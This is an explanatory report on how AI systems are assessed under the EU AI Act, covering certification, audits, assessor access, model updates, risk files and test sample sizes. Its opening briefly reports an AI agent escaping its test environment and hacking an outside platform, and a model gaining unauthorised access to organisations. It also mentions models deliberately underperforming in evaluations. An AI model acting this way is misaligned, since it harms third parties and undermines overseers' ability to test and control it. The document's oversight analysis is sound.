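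The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more closely after two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests for information. The questions concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

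In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty may be that Article 1, in the copy in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, refers to rules for "the placing on the market" of general-purpose models, while the OpenAI agent was still in a test. But under the code, developers should also manage systemic risk during development. If the Act were read to cover only models placed on the market, the AI Office could have trouble acting on what a model does before release, when a product assessment would take place.

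The steps reported up to late November were requests for information. An open letter from three civil society organisations, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, called on the EU to follow them with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. Its main complaint, as Uuk summarises it, is that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

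### Should an independent body certify models?

The main reason to certify a model is that thousands of systems can run on it. If 1,000 small companies each spent €10,000 testing the same model for the same weaknesses, they would spend €10 million in total, and most would have less access to the model than the developer could give a single assessor. If one assessor tested the model instead, companies could concentrate on what is particular to their own product.

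The developer is also best placed to fix what an assessor finds. Suppose the recruitment tool ranks applicants lower when their CVs mention a career break. The tool's maker can rewrite its instructions to the model, correct some of the outputs or rent a different model, but it usually can't retrain the model. Pouget and Zuhdi consider it uncertain how far such companies can reduce bias and unreliability, even when they can adjust the model through further training.

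Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing* and argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model or system.

One argument against certifying general-purpose models is that they have no specific intended purpose, so no single pass mark suits every use. A strict pass mark would exclude models that are harmless in most uses, while with a lenient one, buyers might mistake the certificate for permission to use the model in a hospital.

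Safe components can also make an unsafe system. Brundage and colleagues point out a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software gives it tools and a long series of tasks. But good controls in the surrounding system can keep a worrying model fairly safe. A certificate for the model alone could therefore overstate or understate the risk of the whole system.

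Models are also difficult to test. Pouget and Zuhdi wrote in 2024 that similar inputs could produce very different outputs, and that developers had no agreed approach to reducing the risks. Models have improved greatly since then, but Brundage and colleagues, reviewing practice up to December 2025, found that test questions leak into training data, that benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest, and that attempts to provoke bad behaviour depend on the tester's skill. Developers who follow the code must also guard against models that deliberately do badly in evaluations, a problem that doesn't arise with a product such as a helmet, which can't recognise a test.

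The lack of a defined purpose is a weaker objection to certification for some risks than for others. No legitimate application needs a model that gives a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, so a certifier could set a limit without knowing the use, if the tests were good enough. For ordinary errors, the objection is convincing, and an independent test report would be more useful than a certificate. The report could give the model's error rates for particular tasks and languages, and the maker of each system could decide whether those rates were acceptable.

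Medical software offers a partial precedent. Under the standard IEC 62304, a manufacturer that uses somebody else's software in a device must assess that software's safety, starting with the supplier's documentation. If the documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add its own controls, risk analysis and tests. Pouget and Zuhdi recommend a similar approach for general-purpose models, together with standard requirements for what developers disclose about training data, biases and performance. System makers would then have better evidence, but they would still depend on the developer to repair the model.

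### Auditing the developer instead

Another proposal is to examine the company that makes the models. In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party with access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They use "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the most capable.

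Their main reason for auditing the company is that an accurate finding about one model can still mislead. A developer may tightly control its public model but have an internal version with fewer safeguards and broader permissions. Its public service may be secure while the computers that store its unreleased models are not. Auditors would therefore examine the models, the systems around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions.

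The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe a company is. An auditor could conclude, at a high assurance level, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Work and access | Main limitation | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks or months on one system, mostly through its programming interface | Relies heavily on what the company says | $300,000–600,000 | Possible now |
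| 2: moderate | Several months; internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the inside of models | Can miss problems in areas not sampled, and deliberate concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Can miss very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with investment |
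| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Can miss entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. At the second level, auditors would repeat some of the developer's own evaluations and verify that the models they examined were the ones customers used. The maker of the triage assistant would value both checks, because it largely has to rely on its supplier's claims.

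Private auditors would do most of the audits, under public oversight. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that spreading the work avoids giving one institution too much power. The open letter's signatories want the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims. The EU could combine the two approaches by having the AI Office check some of the private auditors' work. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, so they have a professional interest in this market, though that doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong.

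Auditing the developer still requires an acceptance criterion. Auditors can establish whether a company told the truth and followed its own safety policy, but if that policy is weak and no outside standard is stricter, the company could pass and still release a dangerous model. A management system certificate has the same weakness. The proposal also leaves out companies that build on a model without significantly extending its capabilities, and only parts of it suit models whose parameters anyone can download. A recruitment tool built on a small open model would probably fall outside it altogether.

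## How can an assessor examine a system whose model belongs to another company and keeps changing?

The company behind the hospital triage assistant rents its language model from the model's developer. The assistant sends patients' answers to the developer's servers and receives text in return. The company can show a notified body its own software, its instructions to the model and its test results, but it has neither the model's parameters nor its training data. The developer could also replace the model a month after the notified body issues a certificate.

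### What each level of access reveals

An assessor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. This is enough to run many tests on the triage assistant. The assessor can enter recorded emergency cases and count how often the assistant ranks a heart attack as urgent. They can also describe the same symptoms in broken English, or change only the patient's sex, and see whether the ranking changes.

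The number of cases depends on how much certainty the assessor wants. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, give a formula that medical device manufacturers use to validate inspection methods:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here n is the number of test cases, R is the reliability that the test should demonstrate, and C is the confidence in the result. The formula holds only if the test produces no misses. With 99% reliability and 95% confidence, which are typical values for high-risk inspections, n is 299. An assistant that catches only 99% of heart attacks would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. To demonstrate 99.9% reliability, the assessor would need 2,995 cases. The cases must be independent of one another and resemble the hospital's real patients.

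Logs show what happened outside the test. If the assistant records the model version, the patient's answers and the nurse's decision, an assessor can look up the cases in which nurses overruled the assistant. The developer's documentation can list known weaknesses, such as a language in which the model performs badly. But the assessor has to take much of the documentation on trust, because a few hundred queries aren't enough to confirm how the developer trained the model.

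An assessor who has the model's parameters can run an exact copy of it and record a digital fingerprint of the file to check later whether anyone has altered it. They can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input would push the model towards a wrong answer. They can also train a copy further to see whether behaviour that the developer suppressed comes back. However, nobody can tell whether a model will recognise a heart attack just by looking at its parameters.

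Knowing what was in the training data also helps an assessor interpret scores and choose tests. A high score may only show that the model memorized the test cases if they were in that data. If the data contained few medical conversations with elderly patients, the assessor can test the model more thoroughly on such conversations.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. They wanted auditors to have "white-box" access, which includes the model's parameters, and also to see documentation, code and data from its development. They proposed preventing leaks by having auditors run their analyses on the developer's computers without copying the model, or work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement.

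The access an assessor needs depends on the failure they are looking for. A misread symptom shows up in the output, so a large black-box test provides good evidence about such errors. Rare failures and behaviour that appears only under special conditions are much harder to find this way.

A more recent paper for the think tank CERRE, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), proposes sorting information by sensitivity. Developers would publish general facts about a model and share test results under a confidentiality agreement. They would show the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, only to a regulator or a trusted private body, which would act as an intermediary between the developer and the company that needs the information.

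A notified body could be that trusted body for the triage assistant. It could check whether its test cases had leaked into the training data by entering them in a search tool on the developer's servers that returns only the matches. The triage company would learn the result without seeing the data.

### What a notified body can demand

The triage company's notified body has the same powers to obtain evidence as the call-centre company's. Annex VII sets out these powers, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces its wording in a guide for providers. Point 4.3 covers access to the data sets, which may be remote, and point 4.4 covers further evidence and tests. Point 4.5 allows access to the model as a last resort, subject to intellectual property and trade secret law.

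When the provider rents its model, only point 4.4 is clear about who must act, because it names the provider. Under points 4.3 and 4.5, the notified body "shall be granted" access, but neither point specifies who must grant it. The model's developer has not applied for a certificate and has no contract with the notified body. A lawyer could argue that the wording binds anyone who holds the data, including the developer, but Annex VII provides no way to force the developer to cooperate.

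The notified body can still refuse the certificate, but that hurts the triage company more than the developer, which loses one customer at most. The triage company remains responsible for conformity even if it outsources design or production, as AESIA points out.

Under Article 75(3) of the Act, a market surveillance authority that can't get the information it needs about a general-purpose model may ask the AI Office to enforce access, but a notified body has no such option. An authority investigating a patient's death could therefore obtain evidence that the assessor couldn't get before the assistant went on sale.

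### How Article 25 tries to close the gap

The European Union's July 2026 amendment strengthened two duties to cooperate. One of them, in Article 25(2), requires the maker of a general chatbot to help a company that turns it into a high-risk system. The amended text lists the documentation, information and test access that this help must include.

The triage company will rely mainly on Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement with the supplier of a component. The amendment added AI models to the list of components by name. The company's agreement with the developer could include:

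- the exact version of the model, and notice before any change;
- a test environment that runs the same version as the hospital;
- information about the medical content and languages in the training data;
- confidential access for the notified body.

The triage company would have to negotiate for the last item, because Article 25(4) gives rights to the provider and does not mention notified bodies. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, and standard wording on access for notified bodies would help small companies with little bargaining power.

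The amendment also made a breach of either paragraph punishable under Article 99(4), with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Since Article 25(4) obliges both parties to make the agreement, an authority could also fine the triage company for not having one, even if the developer refused to negotiate. These duties take effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

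The developer doesn't have to meet every request. Schnurr reads Article 25(4) as covering only what the provider needs to meet a specific obligation, and suggests that a provider may ask for more when the component has more influence on the system's risks. The triage assistant's model chooses the follow-up questions and interprets the answers, so on this view the assistant's provider could ask for a lot.

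#### Developers who rule out high-risk use

A developer that rules out high-risk use is exempt from the duty in Article 25(2), but Article 25(4) contains no such exception. Before the final amendment, Schnurr wrote that the relationship between the two paragraphs was unclear, and the final text does not clarify it.

If a developer's terms forbid medical use and the triage company integrates the model anyway, Article 25(4), read literally, still requires an agreement between them. Schnurr proposes that suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk use in their terms, unless they market the product for such uses or have knowingly accepted one. This seems fair to a developer who did not know how its model would be used. But the triage company would then have to find another model, and it would have few to choose from if most leading developers used the same clause.

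#### Suppliers further up the chain

Many companies rent models through a cloud service and have no contract with the developer. Schnurr recommends that the duties in Article 25(4) apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. The cloud service would then collect what it needs from the developer and pass it on.

This is more practical than asking a small company to find and sign up every supplier, including some it may not be able to identify. But it could let a developer avoid the duty by selling through an intermediary, and Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) mostly doesn't address what suppliers owe each other. Several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, provided support or input for the paper. They are not responsible for its contents, but some of them would benefit from narrow duties.

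#### Open models

The duty to make a written agreement covers even open general-purpose models. This is hard to put into practice because anyone can download an open model without contacting its developer, so the two may never have a chance to sign an agreement.

An open model makes some of the assessor's work easier, because the triage company has the parameters and can provide them under point 4.5. The company can also keep the same version for as long as it likes. Access to the training data under point 4.3 remains a problem, since many developers publish a model's parameters but not its training data.

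### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose.

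The concept of substantial modification comes from product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion paper, compares the AI Act's definition with the one in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. In the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and the change has created a different hazard or increased the risk. The AI Act's definition doesn't require a higher risk. Under the Blue Guide, the manufacturer also doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't affect.

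Schnurr distinguishes four places where a change might affect compliance. For the triage assistant, they could look like this:

| Where the change occurs | Example |
|---|---|
| The model | The developer releases a new version |
| The system around it | The assistant gains access to patients' medical histories |
| Safeguards | The company loosens a filter on medical advice |
| Organisation | Nurses review only urgent cases instead of every case |

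Point 4.7 of Annex VII requires the call-centre company to tell its notified body about planned changes, but Article 43(3) does not extend that point to regulated products. The triage company must instead follow medical device law. According to AESIA, that law requires a new procedure for significant changes to a device's design or intended purpose. The maker of the recruitment tool has no notified body, so it decides for itself whether a modification is substantial and, if so, repeats its own assessment.

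Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

#### A silent update

In March, the developer adjusts the model to give shorter answers without changing the model's name. The triage assistant now asks fewer follow-up questions and misses some patients who mention chest pain only when asked. The triage company has changed nothing and may not notice.

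Article 3(23) refers to a change to the system without specifying who makes it, so a careful provider would take responsibility for the update. The developer may not tell the provider about it, and Schnurr observes that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of modifications. Developers also test new versions on a random share of users' requests. If they did this with the hospital's requests, two patients with the same symptoms could get answers from different versions on the same afternoon.

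The company can protect itself by contracting for a fixed version and excluding its patients from such trials. It can also run the same 300 test cases every night. A drop from 290 correct rankings to 270 would be unlikely to happen by chance, but a drop to 287 might. A notified body would have good reason to refuse a certificate to a provider that couldn't prevent or detect silent updates.

#### A version change

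The developer announces that it will retire the model in six months. Its replacement scores better on medical questions overall, but it ranks patients who write in Polish too low. An average score may not show such a decline, so the company needs to compare the two versions by language, age and type of emergency.

Whether the switch is a substantial modification may depend on what the company wrote in its first assessment, because the definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned. The company could have planned for new versions and set a condition, for example that a replacement must miss no more emergencies than the old model in any patient group. But the special rule on changes determined in advance mentions only systems that continue to learn, and a system with a rented model that its developer replaces is not obviously one of them. Schnurr lists a supplier's replacement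 of the underlying model among the cases that need official guidance.

If the switch needs a new assessment, six months may be too short. Assessments of medical devices in Spain have taken 6 to 12 months on average, according to AESIA, and some now take 18. An assessment of a single change should be quicker, but the company can't count on finishing before the old model is no longer available.

A stricter approach is to freeze the model. Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe this as the practice for inspection software in medical device factories, where retraining requires full revalidation. The triage company could freeze an open model, though it would also keep that model's known faults. It could use a frozen version of a rented model only while the developer still offered that version.

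Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. The paper suggests a periodic check on the updates' combined effect as a possible safeguard. Such a check would be valuable because ten updates could each lower the share of heart attacks that the assistant catches by half a percentage point, which might not look substantial, but together they would lower it by five points.

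#### A fine-tune

The triage company fine-tunes the model, training it further on 40,000 past emergency records. This is in some ways easier to assess than the other two changes because the company chose to make it, knows when it happened and can give the notified body the new training data. The company could also have included the planned fine-tuning in its first assessment.

The notified body should still test the whole assistant again, because further training can damage abilities unrelated to the new data. If the old records reflect a habit of taking women's chest pain less seriously, the model may learn that habit too. When the developer retires the underlying model, the company will have to repeat the fine-tuning on a new one.

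Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a new general-purpose model, with a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so fine-tuning on 40,000 triage records is unlikely to qualify.

#### Changes that nobody makes to the assessed system

A system's performance can also deteriorate even if neither its provider nor its model's developer has changed anything. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and a second uses this estimate to set the alarm threshold for monitoring the patient after surgery. The first system's provider recalibrates it, as planned in its assessment, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system now receives estimates unlike those in its validation tests,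 and it may sound the alarm too late. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, and no assessor is responsible for the combination.

AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with little supervision, can change their own behaviour by storing information and reacting to feedback. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts. If the triage assistant saved nurses' corrections and consulted them in later cases, its provider would need a record of every correction and the cases it influenced. Without that record, an assessor could not work out why the assistant triaged patients differently in June than in January.

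### Two existing answers

#### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

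Such a plan would suit the fine-tune. The triage company could propose to retrain the model every year on records from new hospitals and release the result only if it passed a fixed test. The plan would be much less useful for a new version of the developer's model. The FDA expects specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, but the triage company can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet and can only promise to test it when it arrives.

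The European rules also provide less certainty. A notified body examines the triage company's planned changes as part of the technical documentation, but the Act has no separate procedure for authorising a plan. The maker of the recruitment tool both writes and approves its own plan, so it has an incentive to define the planned changes broadly.

#### Composite evaluation in security certification

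Makers of bank cards have long had to certify products that contain another company's component. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, allows this through composite evaluation. One laboratory evaluates the card's chip, then another evaluates the finished card, with its software, and reuses the evidence about the chip.

The first laboratory writes a report for the second, describing the chip's evaluation without revealing all of the manufacturer's secrets. The manufacturer supplies instructions for using the chip securely. The second laboratory checks that the card's software follows these instructions, then tests the chip and software together.

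The triage company's notified body could use a similar report on the language model. The report would give the model's exact version, its results for medical conversations in each language and the conditions under which those results hold. The notified body could then concentrate on the assistant.

The main difficulty is that no such evaluation of the model exists, because the AI Act doesn't require one. A chip is also easier to evaluate separately because it has a limited set of security functions, such as protecting a secret key, which should work the same way in every card that follows the instructions. A language model's behaviour depends on the text it receives, so one sentence in the triage company's instructions could invalidate a result from the first laboratory. A chip also stays the same once it is in the card, but a report on a rented model is useful only while the developer keeps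 that version running.

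## How could an assessor evaluate a provider's risk assessment?

A provider's risk assessment records what could go wrong with a system, how likely and serious that would be, what the provider has done about it and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For the triage assistant, the notified body has to decide whether to believe a record that could run to hundreds of pages.

### What Article 9 requires

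Article 9 of the AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
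3. evaluate any further risks that come to light through monitoring after sale;
4. adopt measures against the risks.

An assessor should expect measures against misuse as well as against the risks of intended use, because paragraph 5 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated, as far as technically feasible. This applies even though the wording on measures mentions only the risks of intended use, which a provider might cite as a reason to do nothing about misuse.

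The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the information it supplies. It covers a screen on which nurses easily overlook an urgent patient, for example, but not a shortage of nurses.

The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The risk that remains from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 does not specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides.

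### What the draft standard adds

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), a draft standard that went out for comment in May 2026, turns these duties into a process. Managers set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. Staff then write a risk management plan, analyse the risks, test the system, choose controls and evaluate the remaining risks. They keep the results in a risk management file, which is the assessor's main source.

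The draft distinguishes a hazard from the events through which it causes harm. In the triage assistant, the hazard might be that the language model misunderstands everyday descriptions of pain. A patient writes that an elephant is sitting on his chest, and the assistant ranks him as non-urgent. He is in a hazardous situation because he is having a heart attack in a waiting room where nobody is watching him. The harm is the damage to his heart. Writing out the sequence helps an assessor see where the provider could have interrupted it.

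VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026) lists controls in order of preference: safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. VDE, a German technical association that sells consulting on the subject, finds no such order in Article 9, although the article's wording points that way. For the patient with chest pain, a design measure would be a fixed rule that ranks any chest complaint as urgent, whatever the language model's output. A protective measure would be an alert that gets a nurse to look at him. The weakest control would be a warning in the manual that the assistant may misread figures of speech, and an assessor should ask why the provider relied on it if a better one was feasible.

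The triage company already has to manage the safety risks of its medical device, usually under the standard ISO 14971, and Article 9 allows it to combine that process with the risk management the article requires. As VDE points out, the company must now also assess possible violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination or intrusion into privacy, and decide when such risks are acceptable.

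The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for this decision but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The triage company would decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, as the developer of a general-purpose model does under the code of practice.

### Checking the list of hazards

An assessor who reads the provider's list of hazards first will tend to think along the same lines, so it is better to draft an independent list before reading the provider's and then compare the two.

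The assessor should start by checking that all the provider's documents describe the same intended purpose. If the triage company's brochure lists 40 supported languages and its risk file covers six, the company has to change one or the other.

The assessor next considers misuse, which CEN-CENELEC defines to include intentional and unintentional behaviour by every type of user, as well as interactions with other AI systems. Patients may exaggerate their symptoms to be seen sooner. A daughter may answer for her father and leave out what she doesn't know. Someone may copy the questions into a translation app that mistranslates "tightness" as "tiredness". A busy nurse may accept every ranking without reading the answers. The assessor can find more examples by watching the assistant in use and reading complaints about similar products.

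The list will probably be weakest on fundamental rights. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with experts and with likely providers and deployers of high-risk systems in five countries. None of the providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical problems and legal or business risks, and some also investigated bias. Nobody working with AI in employment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation, and nobody in education mentioned the right to education.

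These interviews had a small sample and took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, when providers had no standard to follow. Practice may have improved since. Still, an assessor of the recruitment tool should go through the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights article by article and ask how the tool could affect each right. Risks to the provider's own business don't belong on the list, because prEN 18228 does not cover risks to organisations.

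### Tracing each risk to its evidence

For every risk on the list, the assessor should be able to find a control, and for every control, evidence that it works. Part of such a trace for the triage assistant might look like this:

| Risk | Control | Evidence in the file | Assessor's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreads an everyday description of chest pain | A fixed rule ranks every chest complaint as urgent | Results for several hundred descriptions | Write new descriptions and run them |
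| A nurse accepts a wrong ranking | The screen shows the patient's own words beside the ranking | A trial in which nurses saw some deliberately wrong rankings | Count how many the nurses corrected |
| A relative answers for the patient | The assistant asks who is answering and alerts a nurse | Tests with relatives' answers | Repeat some of them in other languages |
| Staff read health data they don't need | Only the treating team can open a record | Access logs and a security test | Try to open a record from another ward's account |

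Gaps are easy to see in this format. The company needs to explain any risk that has no control, and it has no evidence that an untested control works. The assessor should also look for risks that the controls create. For example, if every chest complaint counts as urgent, patients with pulled muscles may delay care for someone with a stroke. Detailed logs help the company reconstruct errors, but they also contain more health data that could leak.

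The estimates need the same scrutiny. Suppose the company calculates that the assistant ranks one urgent patient in 500 too low, that nurses miss one in ten of these errors, and that the delay seriously harms one in five of the patients affected. Together, these figures give one seriously harmed patient in 25,000. But if nurses have learned to trust the assistant and miss half of these errors, the figure is one in 5,000. The rate at which nurses miss errors is often a guess. FRA found that providers and deployers rely heavily on human oversight to reduce risk, and warns that people tend to trust a system's output too much.

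Small risks also add up. Ten hazards that each seriously harm one patient in 50,000 may each look acceptable alone, but together they harm about one in 5,000. Both Article 9 and the draft standard therefore require a judgement on the overall remaining risk.

An assessor could do much of this work without running the system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks and classes each as either a control, which examines processes and documents, or a test of the system's behaviour. Eight of its nine checks for risk management are controls, and the only test is the search for anomalies and new hazards after sale. Stress tests, simulated attacks and fairness measurements are listed under other requirements, such as robustness. An assessor who evaluated risk management separately from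 those requirements could approve a well-organised file whose central claims are false.

### Repeating a sample of the tests

Few assessors will have time to repeat every test. They can repeat the tests that cover the most serious risks, and add a few at random so that the provider can't predict the selection. They need the same version of the model, the same instructions and settings that hospitals will use, and the individual outputs as well as the final scores.

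A repeated test rarely gives exactly the same result. If the company reported 12 errors in 1,000 cases and the assessor finds four in 200, the assessor's rate is higher, but chance could easily explain the difference. Ten errors in 200 would be very unlikely if the company's figure were right.

The assessor should also write new cases. A company that has spent a year improving its assistant on the same 1,000 cases will do well on them, perhaps because it has fixed the assistant's mistakes on those cases one by one. If the assistant ranks 98% of the company's cases correctly but only 90% of equally difficult new ones, the lower figure is the better estimate of its accuracy in hospitals.

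### Why fundamental rights resist numerical limits

Engineers can express a risk to health as the probability of an injury of a certain severity. This works less well for fundamental rights. An employer that rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity breaks the law even if it treats the other 9,999 applicants fairly. A court examining an interference with a right usually asks whether the interference had a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary, and an assessor cannot determine either from a low error rate.

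Severity is hard to grade as well. Pouget and Zuhdi note that the Charter contains 50 rights. Courts normally judge how serious a violation is or what could justify it, and their answers vary between EU countries. There is no common unit for comparing a leaked diagnosis with an unfair rejection. Many violations also go unnoticed, so a provider can't count them.

Even where a provider can measure something, it may have to choose between measures. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for work as electricians, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the required certificate. A recruitment tool that makes no mistakes would select 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To select 40 of each, it would have to leave out ten qualified men and include ten unqualified women. The tool cannot both avoid mistakes and select men and women at the same rate, and which matters more is a legal and political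 question.

Numerical thresholds are still useful for deciding when to investigate. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that a consistent 20% difference in scores between protected groups could warrant investigating a system that evaluates job applicants, and that the threshold might be much lower for access to medical services. If the recruitment tool gave men 75 points on average and women 60, the provider would have to explain why. The difference might have a lawful cause, and a smaller difference would not rule out discrimination.

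### Who should set the limits?

Pouget and Zuhdi reported in 2024 that the experts writing standards at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set limits for fundamental rights because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret the law. The consumer organisation ANEC and the digital rights network EDRi agreed that these decisions should stay within the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the European Commission to issue guidelines or common specifications and to work out the limits with civil society.

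The draft standard leaves the decision with the provider. Its annex on fundamental rights has a section on setting criteria for acceptable interference, but the annex is informative, so a provider can follow the standard without following the annex.

Providers know their systems best, and no public body could quickly set limits for every use of AI. But a provider earns more if it sets a lenient limit, and two companies selling similar recruitment tools could adopt different limits and both comply. Public limits for the most common uses, or at least triggers for investigation, would remove much of this freedom. If the standards committee wrote them, that would raise a separate problem of legitimacy. Most experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation there, including the time it takes and the dominance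 of industry.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants guidance with practical examples for each high-risk area. It considers self-assessment effective only when combined with independent oversight by bodies with expertise in fundamental rights. Until such guidance exists, an assessor can check that the provider set its criteria before it saw the results, gave reasons for them and applied them to every group. A notified body that sees files from several providers can also ask why one company accepts a risk that its competitors have eliminated.

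### What 3,000 tests can show

Suppose the triage company sets a limit for its most serious error: the assistant may rank no more than 0.1% of urgent patients as non-urgent. The assessor runs 3,000 urgent cases and finds no such error. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not occur in 3,000 cases.

If the assessor tests 2,995 cases without a failure, the formula used by medical device manufacturers lets them state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of cases.

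Failures quickly raise the upper bound on the true failure rate. With three failures in 3,000 cases, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the assessor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.26%. The company would not have shown that it meets its own limit.

If hospitals use the assistant for 100,000 urgent patients a year, even an error rate of 0.1% could mean that it ranks 100 of them too low. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how many errors nurses would make without it.

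#### When the cases resemble each other

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but test writers often save time with templates. They might write 300 short cases and produce ten versions of each by changing the patient's name, age or choice of words. If the assistant gets one version wrong, it will probably get some of the others wrong too, so ten versions provide less information than ten separate cases.

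Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of prompts, m is the number made from each template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. A correlation of 0 means that the versions fail independently, and 1 means that they all pass or fail together. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, and the 3,000 prompts are worth only about 545 independent cases. The table shows the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence:

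| Test set | Correlation | Effective sample | Limit if no test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 separate cases | 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1,500 templates, 2 versions each | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 300 templates, 10 versions each | 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 300 templates, 20 versions each | 0.5 | 571 | 0.52% |

Doubling the number of versions from ten to 20 costs another 3,000 tests and gains almost nothing. The company should write more templates instead.

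The assessor can't calculate the correlation from a test without failures. They might estimate it from an older version of the assistant that failed more often. The cautious alternative is to count each template as one case, which gives a sample of 300 and a limit of about 1%.

#### Small groups, strict tests and second attempts

A good overall result may be weak evidence of how well the system works for a minority of patients. If 150 of the 3,000 independent cases are in Polish and none fails, the failure rate for Polish speakers could still be as high as 2%. The assessor therefore has to decide in advance which groups need a large sample of their own.

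A test that allows no failures can also fail good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 independent cases without a failure. The assessor could instead run about 7,750 cases and allow up to three failures. This gives the same protection against passing a bad assistant, and the good one passes 46% of the time. Reducing both the chance of passing a bad assistant and the chance of failing a good one requires still more cases.

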